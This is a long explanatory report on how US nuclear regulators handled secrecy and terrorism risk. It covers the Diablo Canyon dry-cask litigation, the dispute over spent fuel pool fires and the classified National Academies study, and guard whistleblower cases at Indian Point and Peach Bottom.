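In December 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns Diablo Canyon, applied to store used fuel there in up to 140 dry casks. Each cask is a welded steel canister inside a concrete shell that lets air circulate to cool the canister. The company expected its existing storage to fill up in 2006, and the reactors could not have kept running after that without more space.

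Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a local resident asked for a hearing in July 2002. The licensing board admitted a contention about PG&E's finances but rejected one about the environmental effects of terrorism and referred it to the commissioners. In January 2003 the commissioners rejected it too, relying mainly on their decision a month earlier about a site in Utah.

In that case, a company called Private Fuel Storage wanted to keep used fuel on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation. The State of Utah asked the NRC to assume that terrorists would crash a fully loaded jumbo jet into the site and to study the consequences. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2002), the commissioners gave four reasons for leaving terrorism out of environmental reviews:

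- An attack was too far removed from the natural or expected consequences of granting a licence.
- Nobody could determine the risk of an attack, so an analysis would be close to meaningless.
- Utah was asking for a "worst case" analysis, which the Act does not require.
- A public process was the wrong forum for sensitive security information.

The commissioners said they were already addressing terrorism. They had ordered plants to strengthen their defences and were studying aircraft crashes under the Atomic Energy Act, so they saw no benefit in repeating the work in an environmental review.

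### The Ninth Circuit's answers in 2006

Mothers for Peace and its allies took the Diablo Canyon decision to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They lost their claims under the Atomic Energy Act, including a demand for a hearing on the security of the whole plant, which the judges held did not belong in a case about a storage site. But in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), Judge Sidney Thomas rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for excluding terrorism from the environmental review.

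On causation, the NRC had argued that if agencies had to consider terrorism here, they would have to do so for every highway, dam and bridge. It had not answered the group's argument that the casks would attract attackers. The court found it hard to reconcile the NRC's claim that an attack was "remote and speculative" with its "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat. This inconsistency is real but perhaps less damaging than the court suggested, since people sensibly take precautions against events they consider very unlikely.

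The NRC's argument about probability was weaker. It defined risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, and said it had no useful way to estimate the probability. Yet in the same order it guessed that the probability of a jet hitting the Utah site and causing a catastrophe was "minuscule". The Ninth Circuit held that the agency did not need a numerical estimate and could examine likely methods of attack, the facility's weak points and the amount of radiation that might escape, as it already did when planning security.

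The court agreed that the Act does not require a worst-case analysis. The White House council that oversees environmental reviews had dropped that requirement in 1986. But the judges thought the NRC had misunderstood the groups, who had asked it to study the range of effects an attack would probably have, not only the most extreme.

The secrecy argument mattered most for public accountability. The commissioners had warned that hearings would examine "where and how nuclear facilities are vulnerable" and might help terrorists. They noted that the law required them to protect Safeguards Information, and argued that even confidential reviews would increase the risk of leaks. The court answered that under *Weinberger*, security could change how an agency conducted an environmental review but could not excuse it from doing one. The court added that the need to keep the NRC's findings secret did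 not explain why the agency refused to accept information from the public.

This last point is persuasive, because a resident can give an agency evidence without receiving any secrets. But if the NRC received the evidence and then rejected it for secret reasons, the resident would not know whether the agency had taken it seriously. The court did not tell the NRC how to solve this problem, and it did not require a full impact statement.

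### An eight-page assessment

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in early 2007. Meanwhile, PG&E had been building the storage site. In September 2006 the commissioners refused to intervene because the company was not yet loading fuel, so they saw no imminent irreparable harm (NRC, 2006). Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented. In August 2007 the NRC reported in a supplementary environmental assessment that PG&E planned to start moving fuel into the casks in mid-2008.

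The assessment was eight pages long. NRC staff used information from law enforcement and intelligence agencies to select attacks they considered plausible, including a large aircraft impact and a ground assault. They then took radiation estimates from general studies of storage sites and checked whether those studies' assumptions suited Diablo Canyon's casks and weather. They concluded that even in the most severe of these attacks, the nearest resident would probably receive well under 5 rem, the usual yearly limit for an American radiation worker. They therefore found no significant environmental effect and decided that a full impact statement was unnecessary.

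The staff withheld the details of the attacks and the amount of radioactive material each would release. Readers could compare the 5 rem figure with a safety limit but could not check how the staff had reached that figure. The dose depends heavily on how much material escapes, and that amount depends on which attacks the staff considered plausible.

Mothers for Peace argued that the assessment had left out a credible attack in which the used fuel and its zirconium casing caught fire and contaminated a wide area. The group inferred this from the small radiation doses in the assessment. It also objected that the assessment did not discuss contaminated land or illnesses that are not immediately fatal, such as later cancers.

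### The request for a closed hearing

The group asked for access to the underlying studies in a closed hearing. In January 2008 the commissioners refused, but they ordered the staff to list the documents it had used and give the legal exemption for each one it withheld. They later had a presiding officer check the list. They also agreed to consider the argument about land and illness, but would not admit the argument about the fire because examining it would require "substantial disclosure" of protected information.

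The commissioners heard oral argument in July. Diane Curran, the group's lawyer, argued that the NRC should at least publish the broad outlines of its analysis, according to an account posted by the anti-nuclear group NIRS. In October, the commissioners decided in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2008) that the assessment was adequate. They found that the group had offered little evidence about land contamination or illness and was mostly trying to reopen the question of which attacks to study. They also concluded that the risks of sharing secret material outweighed any benefit, even under a protective order limiting what recipients could do with it.

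Jaczko dissented again, calling the staff's support for its claim to have studied the surrounding land "remarkably thin" (Santa Maria Sun, *Terrorism isn't a problem for Diablo Canyon, feds say*). His criticism carries some weight because a commissioner could see what the published version left out.

Mothers for Peace returned to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that two laws together entitled it to a closed hearing. It said that the environmental law required the NRC to consider the effects of an attack as fully as possible, and that the Atomic Energy Act gave interested parties the right to take part in the agency's hearings. The group did not dispute that the documents were exempt from public release, but it said that a party to the case, bound to secrecy, was in a different position from the general public.

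The same three judges who had ruled for the group in 2006 ruled against it. NEPA does not require a hearing, and the Atomic Energy Act does not specify what a hearing must include. Thomas (2011) wrote in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that *Weinberger* did not distinguish between the public and the parties to a case. The judges acknowledged that the NRC might have procedures for closed hearings, and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the right clearances. But no law required such a hearing, so the decision belonged to the commissioners.

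The NRC was right that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. It could also argue that outsiders know less than intelligence agencies about what terrorists are likely to do. However, the main dispute was whether one kind of attack was plausible and how much radioactive material it would release. That is partly an engineering question, and an outside expert could have tested the staff's reasoning on it. The court had said in 2006 that the NRC must listen to the public's evidence, but in 2011 it let the agency meet that requirement mainly by stating that the staff knew about the fire scenario and had assured the commissioners that it did not change their conclusion.

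### Obtaining Safeguards Information under a protective order

The NRC's refusal at Diablo Canyon was not its only possible response, because it has a procedure for sharing Safeguards Information with parties and potential parties. The standard instructions in its hearing notices have worked roughly as follows:

1. Within ten days of the notice, the group asks for access. It names each lawyer or expert who would read the material and explains why each needs it. Each person also submits a background form, fingerprints and a fee of a few hundred dollars.
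2. NRC staff have about ten days to decide whether the group is likely to have standing and whether each person has a need to know.
3. The NRC checks each person's background. The standard timetable allows about six months for this.
4. A presiding officer issues a protective order, and each reader signs an agreement not to disclose the information.
5. The readers set up approved storage, which the NRC may inspect, or read the documents at a place that already has it.
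6. The group has 25 days after gaining access to file contentions based on what it has read.

A group that is refused access to a document can challenge the refusal before a presiding officer. The need-to-know test is particularly difficult to meet because the group has to explain why it needs a document it has not seen. Even states have had to request access, as in November 2002, when the State of Utah (2002) asked to see, under a protective order, a secret NRC order on security at fuel storage sites and to be allowed to file contentions about it.

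The procedure has worked in some cases, including an earlier one at Diablo Canyon. In 1980 an NRC appeal board held closed sessions on the plant's security plan, and Mothers for Peace took part under a protective order. The board later found the plan adequate. In 2004 and 2005 a licensing board held closed hearings on security for a test of plutonium fuel at the Catawba plant in South Carolina. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a regional citizens' group, took part with Curran as its lawyer and Edwin Lyman as its expert. The plant's owner received permission for the test.

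These groups did not stop the projects, but they could question the evidence, which Mothers for Peace could not do in 2008. The law treated the cases differently because the earlier ones concerned whether security met the NRC's rules, while the 2008 case concerned an environmental study. That difference does not show that a closed hearing in 2008 would have been more dangerous than the earlier ones, and an actual security plan is probably at least as useful to an attacker as a study of radiation doses.

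The fees are small compared with the cost of a lawyer, an expert and secure storage. Access also limits what a group can say afterwards. An expert who finds a weakness in the secret documents can tell the judges but not the residents who are paying for the work. Those residents must trust their expert instead of the NRC, which is still an improvement for them because they chose the expert.

### Disagreement between the courts

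In March 2009, between the two Diablo Canyon rulings, the Third Circuit decided that the NRC did not have to study terrorism when renewing a reactor licence. New Jersey had asked the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before extending the plant's licence by twenty years. Judge Jane Roth explicitly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

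Roth relied on Supreme Court decisions that require a "reasonably close causal relationship" between an agency's action and an environmental effect. An aircraft attack would require a crime by someone else and a failure by the agencies responsible for stopping it, and the NRC has no authority over the airspace above a plant. Roth compared the NRC to the fertiliser makers in an earlier case, in which the same court did not hold them responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. She also noted that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility, while Oyster Creek already existed.

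The argument about control is only partly convincing, because the NRC can influence how much damage an aircraft does even though it cannot stop one. At Diablo Canyon, California's energy commission had asked how the NRC considered possible attacks when deciding on the design and spacing of the casks and the use of earth banks. A study of an attack could inform those decisions.

The Third Circuit also gave a second reason that does not depend on causation. In a 1996 study covering all reactor licence renewals, the NRC had concluded that sabotage would release no more radiation than a severe accident, whose effects it had already examined. New Jersey had not explained why an aircraft attack would be different, or shown that the NRC could analyse the risk more meaningfully. This is reasonable if the comparison is correct, but New Jersey could not easily test the comparison without access to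 the NRC's security studies.

Outside the Ninth Circuit, the NRC continued to maintain that the law did not require it to study terrorism. Whether residents get an environmental study of an attack has therefore depended partly on where they live. Even in the West, the requirement has been modest. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Ninth Circuit later accepted the Energy Department's study of a terrorist attack on a biological laboratory at Livermore, California. The court also found that the Navy broke the law by withholding appendices to an impact statement when the appendices could have been published in part, but it held that the error was harmless, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

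### Changes since 2025

The Supreme Court has since made environmental challenges harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court held that the agency approving a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells and refineries. It also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of environmental studies.

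*Seven County* did not mention terrorism or overrule the 2006 Diablo Canyon decision. Its facts also differed, since radiation from an attacked storage site would come from the project itself, not a separate one. But its emphasis on deference makes it easier for the NRC to defend a short assessment, and its discussion of causation somewhat supports the Third Circuit's view. A group that brought the Diablo Canyon case today would probably find it harder to win, even in the Ninth Circuit.

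The rules for these reviews are changing too. Congress amended the Act in 2023 to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and set page limits and deadlines. In 2025 the White House council withdrew its government-wide regulations, which both the NRC and the Ninth Circuit had relied on in discussing worst-case analysis. The 2025 executive order behind the NRC's proposed security rule also directed the agency to revise its environmental regulations, streamline its public hearings and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. A six-month background check would take a third of that time. Unless the NRC also speeds up access to Safeguards Information, a group's expert might receive the documents too late to affect the decision.

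## The spent fuel pool dispute and the classified National Academies study

At Diablo Canyon, the NRC would not let outsiders question its secret studies of a fire in used fuel. A few years earlier, Congress had asked independent scientists to examine a similar risk at the pools where reactors store used fuel, and had given them access to classified material. They delivered a secret report in July 2004. The public version took almost nine months longer because the NRC and the scientists disagreed about what it should contain.

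### Why used fuel sits in water

Fuel stays hot after it leaves a reactor because its radioactive atoms keep decaying. After several days it gives off about 100 kilowatts of heat per metric ton, and after five years only two or three. Water carries the heat away and shields workers from radiation. Every operating plant therefore needs a pool, and most dry casks can take only fuel that has been out of the reactor for at least five years.

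Plant owners expected to send their spent fuel away for reprocessing, which recovers usable uranium and plutonium, rather than keep so much of it at the plants. But the reprocessing industry "never materialized" on a large scale in the United States, according to the owner of a Connecticut plant quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Spent-Fuel Storage at Nuclear Reactors*. In the 1970s plants began replacing the open racks in their pools with denser, closed ones, according to Thompson (2013), an independent analyst and longtime critic of pool storage. Many pools came to hold fuel at about five times the density their designers had intended. The walls of the closed racks absorb neutrons, which prevents a chain reaction, but they would obstruct airflow if the pool lost its water.

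Without water, recently unloaded fuel could become hot enough to ignite its cladding, the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the uranium. A fire could release caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and contaminates land with penetrating radiation. Such a fire has never happened. In a 2001 study, the NRC estimated that if a pool lost only its cooling system, the water would boil away slowly enough to give operators about 100 hours to act. The NRC also found that the newest fuel might ignite within a few hours of being uncovered.

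Dry casks need no pumps, and they divide older fuel among many strong containers, which would make it harder for an attacker to damage a large amount at once. Moving older fuel into casks would leave less caesium in the pool for a fire to release and more space for air or water to cool the remaining fuel, although the hottest fuel would stay in the pool.

### The 2003 paper

The public dispute began with *Reducing the Hazards from Stored Spent Power-Reactor Fuel in the United States* (Alvarez, Beyea et al., 2003). Its eight authors, who included Edwin Lyman and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, reviewed 25 years of studies done for the NRC and added their own estimates of how far the radioactive material would spread.

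They started with a typical pool holding 400 metric tons of used fuel and about 35 million curies of caesium-137. A large reactor core contains about 5 million, and the Chernobyl accident released about 2 million. Following an earlier Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the NRC, they assumed that a fire would release between 10 and 100 per cent of the pool's caesium. They then calculated where the wind would carry it, using a simple formula and a computer model that the NRC also used.

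The smaller release would heavily contaminate 3,500 to 6,000 square kilometres and the larger one 45,000 to 50,000, compared with about 700 around Chernobyl. Living in such an area for ten years would raise a person's risk of dying from cancer by roughly one percentage point, or more in the worst places. The paper also cited Brookhaven's estimates of 54,000 to 143,000 extra cancer deaths and costs of $117 billion to $566 billion.

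Those death estimates were too high for a typical plant. In 2003 the NRC criticised Brookhaven's population figures. A follow-up paper in 2004, led by Jan Beyea, one of the eight authors, used more accurate population densities and estimated 2,000 to 6,000 deaths, according to the National Academies' *Previous Studies on Safety and Security of Pool Storage*. This part of the argument worked as scientific arguments should, because anyone could look up how many people live near American reactors.

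Alvarez and colleagues proposed moving all fuel more than five years old into casks within a decade. They estimated that moving about 35,000 tons would cost $3.5 billion to $7 billion and would cut the caesium in an average pool to about a quarter of its previous level. Plants could then go back to open racks for the newer fuel.

Since nobody could estimate the probability of an attack, the paper calculated how likely a fire would have to be for the plan to pay for itself. The required chance of one such fire at any American pool in 30 years was 0.7 per cent if the fire released all of the pool's caesium, and about 5 per cent if it released a tenth. Using the NRC's 2001 figures, the paper put the chance of a fire from accidents alone at 0.2 to 0.7 per cent over the same period. Congress and the NRC would have to decide how much terrorism added to that.

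### The NRC's rebuttal and the authors' reply

The NRC's commissioners objected before the paper was in print. At a public meeting in March 2003, Edward McGaffigan mocked its peer review and called the journal a house publication of anti-nuclear activists. Harold Feiveson, the journal's editor, replied in an open letter, which the NRC has posted. He wrote that five scientists had reviewed the paper, including Allan Benjamin, who had led the 1979 study that much of the paper relied on. Benjamin found no technical problems but disagreed with the authors about whether their solution was worth its cost.

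In April the commissioners told staff to write a critique explaining how the paper departed from the agency's research. The NRC's chairman, Diaz, sent it to Feiveson in August (Diaz 2003). The staff argued that the paper had no basis for its probabilities, exaggerated the release and the damage, and underestimated the cost of casks by at least half. They concluded that together these errors distorted the result "by orders of magnitude".

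The staff's general point was reasonable. Many of the older studies had deliberately used pessimistic assumptions to show that the risk from accidents was acceptable even under those conditions. Such assumptions are useful for that purpose, but they can mislead someone deciding how to spend several billion dollars.

The complaint about probabilities was weaker. In their *Response by the Authors to the NRC Review* (2003), Alvarez and colleagues pointed out that they had offered break-even figures, not forecasts, and that the staff had left out the sentence that said so. Any reader could settle this by opening the paper. Other parts of the dispute were harder to settle from outside:

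| Question | The NRC's position in 2003 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| How much caesium would escape? | Older estimates were probably about ten times too high | The older studies, but not the new analysis |
| How much damage would it do? | The Brookhaven study assumed too many people nearby | Population figures |
| What would the casks cost? | At least twice the authors' estimate | Industry prices, but not the NRC's calculation |
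| Could a crashing aircraft breach a pool? | Older studies greatly overstated the chance | General engineering research, but not the classified results |
| How likely is an attack? | Nobody can say with confidence | Very little, and the NRC had no reliable estimate either |

Only the question about aircraft clearly involved information that an attacker might want. The authors asked why the NRC could not publish its cost estimates or its model of how a fire spreads. They agreed that weaknesses at particular plants should stay secret and had left such details out of their paper.

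They had also asked the agency to publish its new analysis before criticising theirs. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's research director, replied that outside experts normally reviewed such work before publication, but that this time the agency had released some results first because of the threat of terrorism and the "heightened government and public interest". He promised an unclassified summary and a review by outside experts with security clearances. The NRC was therefore using unfinished and unreviewed work to rebut a peer-reviewed paper.

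The amount of caesium released mattered most. If the NRC was right that a fire would release about a tenth as much as older estimates, and that casks would cost twice as much, the break-even probability would rise to around 10 per cent in 30 years. The risk of accidents alone would then fall far short of justifying the plan. But the authors suspected that the lower release figure assumed a fire would not spread from new fuel to old. Another NRC staff publication from 2003 had concluded that a fire in a densely packed pool "would probably spread to most or all" of the pool. Without access to the new analysis, outsiders could not tell why the agency had apparently changed its mind.

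### What Congress asked the Academies to do

Congress turned to the National Academies because of these conflicting public claims. The Academies are private, non-profit bodies of scientists, engineers and doctors that advise the government. Congress wanted to know how risky the pools were, whether casks were safer, whether one cask design was better than another, and whether terrorists could steal spent fuel for a "dirty bomb". It asked for a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public.

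The NRC paid for the study through a grant, and the Department of Homeland Security also sponsored it. The geophysicist Louis Lanzerotti chaired the 15-member committee, which included specialists in heat transfer, structural engineering, weapons and terrorism, as well as a retired NRC official. The committee studied both its own attack scenarios and ones the NRC supplied. For each class of attack, it looked for the worst physically realistic consequences but did not try to estimate how likely the attack was.

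The reviewers of the public report came from both sides of the earlier dispute. They included von Hippel and Allison Macfarlane, who had both co-written the 2003 paper, and Richard Meserve, who had chaired the NRC until that year. The Academies did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions, but people with such different views would probably have noticed an obvious bias.

### Nine months of negotiation

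The NRC began discussing its security concerns about the unclassified version with the committee in August 2004, and the talks were still going on the following spring. *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* (Wald, 2005) reported that the two sides by then disagreed about both how vulnerable the pools were and how much of that disagreement the public should hear. An NRC task force later blamed part of the difficulty on the grant, which used standard wording instead of terms written for this study.

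On 14 March 2005 the NRC sent Congress its response to the classified report and made the response public. It agreed that each plant needed its own analysis and said it was working on these analyses (NRC, 2005). But it argued that some of the committee's recommendations were unnecessary and lacked an adequate technical basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Threat Is Seen at Nuclear Reactors* (2005). The Academies' study director called the NRC's account of the findings "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

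For about three weeks, the public could read the NRC's criticism of the classified study but not the study itself. The NRC may not have intended this, since Congress had asked it to respond. It was still unfair to the committee, whose members could say that the agency had misrepresented them but could not publish the passages that would prove it. Some of the study's conclusions came out anyway. On 28 March the Washington Post reported that the study had found the pools vulnerable to attack, as Salon's *A widening pool of nuclear worries* (2005) noted.

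The Academies released the public version on 6 April. Congressman Edward Markey, who had pressed for its release, said the NRC had finally dropped its "unreasonable objections" (Edward Markey's office, 2005). The NRC told him in May that the published text contained the "vast majority" of the information in the draft it had reviewed. If so, most of the nine months was spent arguing over a small part of the text. That part may have been the most dangerous, but outsiders cannot compare the draft with the published version.

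### What the committee found

The public report, the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), contains all the findings and recommendations of the classified report, though the committee reworded some and removed sensitive details. Its main conclusion was that an attack that partly or completely drained a pool could, under some conditions, start a spreading fire and release a large amount of radioactive material. The committee thought a successful attack would be difficult but possible, and that the theft of enough fuel for a significant dirty bomb was unlikely.

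This settled an important part of the dispute, because a committee with access to classified material had confirmed the claim by the NRC's critics that a fire was possible. The committee also judged that some of the release estimates by Alvarez and colleagues "should not be dismissed". It put its reasons in the classified report, so the public did not learn which estimates it meant or why.

The committee did not decide whether plants should move their older fuel into casks. Congress had not asked it to, and the members wanted more engineering and cost studies first. They found that casks had inherent security advantages, with only small differences between designs. They also thought the NRC might find earlier transfers prudent at some plants. Pools differ widely, with some below ground and others high in the reactor building, so residents would not have learned much about their own plant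 from a single national answer.

Some of the recommended measures were much cheaper than casks. Plants could place the hottest fuel among older, cooler fuel to spread the heat more evenly. The committee thought all plants could probably do this quickly and at little cost. Plants could also install water sprays that would work even if the pool or its building were badly damaged. An outside engineer could assess the logic of both measures without knowing how anyone might attack a pool.

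The committee could not judge whether the guards and other security measures around the pools were good enough because, according to the National Academies, the NRC did not provide enough information. The committee recommended that an independent organisation assess those measures. It also had trouble getting information on the design basis threat, the attack that a plant is supposed to defeat. As a result, even scientists examining the risk at Congress's request could not compare a pool's protection with that attack.

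### Secrecy between the people doing the work

The committee found that security restrictions were slowing efforts to make used fuel safer. In one case, Sandia National Laboratories was studying aircraft impacts for the NRC while EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, studied them for plant owners. The NRC's restrictions kept EPRI from seeing Sandia's physical tests, which would have helped EPRI check its own models. When EPRI finished, the NRC declared the results Safeguards Information, and some of the analysts lost access to their own work.

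Analysts at Entergy, a company that owned several reactors, also could not compare results with Sandia's team, although both were modelling what would happen if a pool lost water and their methods were much alike. The National Research Council reported that some NRC staff were privately frustrated too, because they could not share information that they knew would help the industry. The committee blamed the classification rules and the need for approval from senior managers, not unwillingness among the staff.

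These examples are strong evidence against the way the NRC applied its rules, because the people it excluded worked for the companies that would have to make any changes. The committee accepted that the NRC should withhold anything useful to terrorists, but thought the agency could tell the public in general terms what threats it was considering and what it was doing about them. It also thought more contact with independent analysts could improve the NRC's own work.

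Petitioners outside the government soon cited the public report, along with the NRC's 2001 study, as new information that should change the agency's environmental review for renewing reactor licences (NRC, 2008). The NRC rejected the petitions. The report gave the agency's critics an authoritative statement that a fire was possible, but no plant-by-plant evidence that the risk was large enough to require a different decision.

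### Fukushima and the cost-benefit analysis

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Terrorism and Spent Fuel Storage* recounts that officials there and in the United States feared that one or more pools might lose their water. An explosion had wrecked the building around the pool at Unit 4, making the danger seem more immediate. The fuel did not catch fire, and investigators later attributed the explosion to hydrogen from the neighbouring reactor, according to EPRI. The accident showed how hard it can be to find out what is happening in a pool during a disaster, though it did not show that a pool fire was likely.

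Interest in the American pools later revived. GAO reviewed the risks in 2012 and recommended that the NRC develop a way to locate all its classified studies of used fuel. The NRC generally agreed, although it had spent years telling critics that such studies supported its position.

In 2013 the NRC studied what a severe earthquake would do to a pool and then estimated the costs and benefits of moving fuel into casks sooner. Its staff concluded that the benefits were too small to justify a new requirement, and in 2014 the commissioners ended the work. The analysis covered accidents but left out sabotage.

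Congress had meanwhile asked the Academies to study the lessons of Fukushima. The second part of the study, the National Academy of Sciences' *Lessons learned from the Fukushima nuclear accident for improving safety and security*, appeared in 2016 and revisited the earlier findings on spent fuel. The new committee criticised the omission of sabotage and recommended a fuller assessment of both pools and casks that included attacks as well as accidents.

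Leaving sabotage out of the calculation has the same effect as setting its probability at zero, and the NRC plainly does not believe the probability is zero, since it requires armed guards at every plant. The NRC could reply that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an attack. The earlier committee had reached the same conclusion, as the National Academies noted in 2016. But the break-even method in the 2003 paper does not require such an estimate. The NRC could publish how likely a fire would have to be to justify the cost of casks, and let Congress and the public judge whether the real risk might be that high.

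The 2016 committee found that the NRC had carried out most of the earlier recommendations but not two of them, according to a summary reposted by Kearney (2016). The agency had not analysed how pools would withstand particular attacks described in the classified 2004 report. The other unmet recommendation was apparently for an independent assessment of security measures. The first committee had said that it could not judge those measures, and twelve years later the public still had no independent assessment of them.

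In the journal Science in May 2017, Lyman, von Hippel and Michael Schoeppner argued that the NRC had made casks look less worthwhile in its cost-benefit analysis by excluding terrorism and ignoring damage more than 50 miles from a plant. Both choices were visible in the published analysis, so challenging them did not require secret information. Supporters of nuclear power disputed the article, including the blog Atomic Insights in *Spent Fuel Pools Protect The Public. Don't Believe Skeptics*.

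The NRC still does not require plants to move older fuel out of their pools early. Owners load casks mainly when they need the space, so a pool can stay nearly full even as the number of casks outside grows. Residents can find out how a pool fire would start and roughly how far contamination might spread, but they have to trust the NRC and the plant's owner on whether an attacker could drain the local pool and whether the emergency sprays would work in time.

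The security rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 could make those questions more important. Under the proposed exemption for plants where attackers could not achieve any target set, a plant's analysis of its pool, which the public would not be able to read, could help decide whether the plant needs any armed guards.

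## Whistleblowers, guard surveys and leaks

The National Academies could not assess the guards around the fuel pools, but some guards had already begun to speak out. Much of what the public knows about everyday security at nuclear plants came from these guards, a leaked company report and a video that one guard secretly filmed. In a later case, two NRC engineers complained that a security label was hiding a flood hazard.

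### The 2002 interviews

After POGO had investigated security at nuclear weapons sites, guards from commercial power plants began contacting it in early 2002 with similar concerns, according to its *Championing Responsible National Security Policy*. POGO told the Senate that it took a group of these guards to brief a dozen congressional offices that April. It interviewed more than 20 guards at 13 plants with a total of 24 reactors for its *Nuclear Power Plant Security*.

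Guards at only one in four plants were confident they could defeat a terrorist attack. More than half of those interviewed said their plants had met the demand for extra guards after September 2001 with overtime instead of hiring, sometimes six 12-hour shifts in a row. Industry executives claimed that guards spent 90 hours a year requalifying with their weapons, but most of the guards described two or three hours, once a year. At six sites, guards earned less than the janitors. Nearly all the guards worried about the lack of guidance on when they could shoot, a problem GAO also found the following year.

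These interviews cannot show how common the problems were. Guards who were content with their jobs had little reason to contact POGO, and with about two guards per plant, the "one in four" figure depends on the impressions of very few people. POGO found that military specialists who tested plant security, as well as current and former NRC officials, shared most of the guards' concerns. It later interviewed more than 150 guards at over 30 plants, a much larger sample, but one with the same bias if guards still came forward by choice.

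The NRC checked some of the claims against its own records. Meserve (2003), then the agency's chairman, told Congresswoman Nita Lowey that after the report came out, the regional offices searched their files and found similar complaints about several plants. The agency apparently had not put these complaints together before. Staff also reviewed eight weeks of guards' working hours.

In April 2003 the NRC ordered limits on guards' hours. POGO's *NRC Feeling Heat on Fire Safety* linked the order to press reports and POGO's own findings that guards had been working 60 to 72 hours a week. The publicity probably helped, but Meserve wrote that the agency had been reviewing the issues since a Senate hearing in June 2002, before POGO's report appeared.

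### The leaked survey at Indian Point

Indian Point is about 35 miles north of Manhattan. In November 2001 its owner, Entergy, commissioned an independent investigation after employees raised concerns about security at Unit 2, where Wackenhut supplied the guards. The investigators interviewed 59 security officers and apparently initiated the contact, so their sample was probably less biased towards people with complaints than POGO's.

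Entergy's report is dated January 2002, and the NRC has a copy in its files. Only 19 per cent of the officers, or about 11 people, said they could adequately defend the plant after the September attacks. Fifty-nine per cent believed the environment was "chilled", meaning that guards feared retaliation if they raised concerns. Of those who had raised issues, 42 per cent said their issues had been addressed. Nuclear Engineering International apparently misunderstood "chilled" and reported that the guards had described a very relaxed attitude to raising security issues.

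The report became public late in 2002. On 10 December Senator Hillary Clinton asked the NRC what it was doing about the problems, and the agency began a special inspection the next day. The full results are Safeguards Information, but NRC's *Special Inspection of Nuclear Reactor Safeguards* (2003) summarises them. The inspectors found no violations. They asked some 25 guards whether they feared retaliation, and all but one said they would not hesitate to raise safety concerns. However, one guard thought 80 per cent of the force at Unit 3 would be reluctant.

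The inspectors also confirmed some of the guards' complaints. They found that training weapons were poorly maintained and that staff were using a privately owned laptop for Safeguards Information. They concluded that Entergy could have acted sooner when guards first raised these problems. Most of the guards they interviewed thought morale was low.

The NRC later confirmed the 19 per cent figure but gave it less weight. It pointed out that the investigators had questioned the guards soon after the attacks, and that some guards feared a threat beyond the design basis threat, which is the one the plant was required to defeat. When the NRC's own inspectors asked about the design basis threat, the guards said they could meet it. Both sets of answers may be accurate, since a guard could reasonably believe that the plant met the NRC's standard and that the standard was too low.

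The NRC's answer on retaliation is less convincing. In a letter to Senator Charles Schumer, it said the guards' reluctance concerned matters such as labour issues, not safety or security. But excessive overtime is a labour issue that also affects security, because tired guards are less alert.

Entergy ended Wackenhut's contract and employed the guards directly in March 2003. A class of about 24 new officers had already cut required overtime at Unit 2 by as much as half, and the company planned to hire 50 more. In CNN's *Interview With Edwin Lyman, Jack Devine* (2003), Entergy said it had spent $7 million on security since the attacks, and its spokesman was "very confident" in the plant's defences. Lyman warned on the programme that an upcoming mock attack would reveal little about the plant's security on an ordinary day, because the plant had months of notice. The guards defeated repeated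 mock attacks that July.

### Peach Bottom

Wackenhut supplied the guards at Exelon's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In March 2007 a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC on behalf of guards who were afraid to complain themselves. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, later reconstructed what happened to his letter.

He reported that exhausted guards were napping for ten minutes or more and waking one another to answer radio checks. He warned that questioning them would not work because they kept quiet for fear of retaliation. He suggested cameras in the guard towers and in the "ready room", where guards not at a post waited in case of an attack. He also asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon about the letter.

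The NRC's regional office decided the complaint raised no immediate safety issue, partly because it had not been able to confirm similar complaints in 2005. On 30 April it sent Exelon a summary that left out the details about radio checks and the suggestion to watch the staging area. NRC inspectors began a five-day security inspection at the plant the same day, but the office did not ask them to look into the complaint.

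Exelon's investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards and never visited the ready room. On 30 May the company reported that it could not substantiate the claims and listed several precautions, including random observations of guards in the towers. NRC staff doubted that such observations were feasible, but did not ask how Exelon carried them out. The staff made one telephone call about the radio checks and closed the case as unsubstantiated on 22 August.

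Meanwhile, on four occasions between March and August, a guard had filmed inattentive colleagues in the ready room. He recorded ten guards, all from one team. Exelon had not interviewed anyone on that team. On 10 September a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told the NRC about the video but would give no details. This time the regional office met the same day and treated the matter as potentially significant, although the March letter had contained far more information. The video aired on national television, and an NRC inspection team confirmed in November that it was genuine.

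The Inspector General found that the regional office had not followed the agency's directive, which encouraged staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to licensees, but not allegations against a licensee's management. Two of the letter's three concerns were allegations against Exelon's managers. Guards feared retaliation from them and claimed that the managers knew about the sleeping. The former manager told the Inspector General that if the NRC had called him, he could have named guards who would confirm his account.

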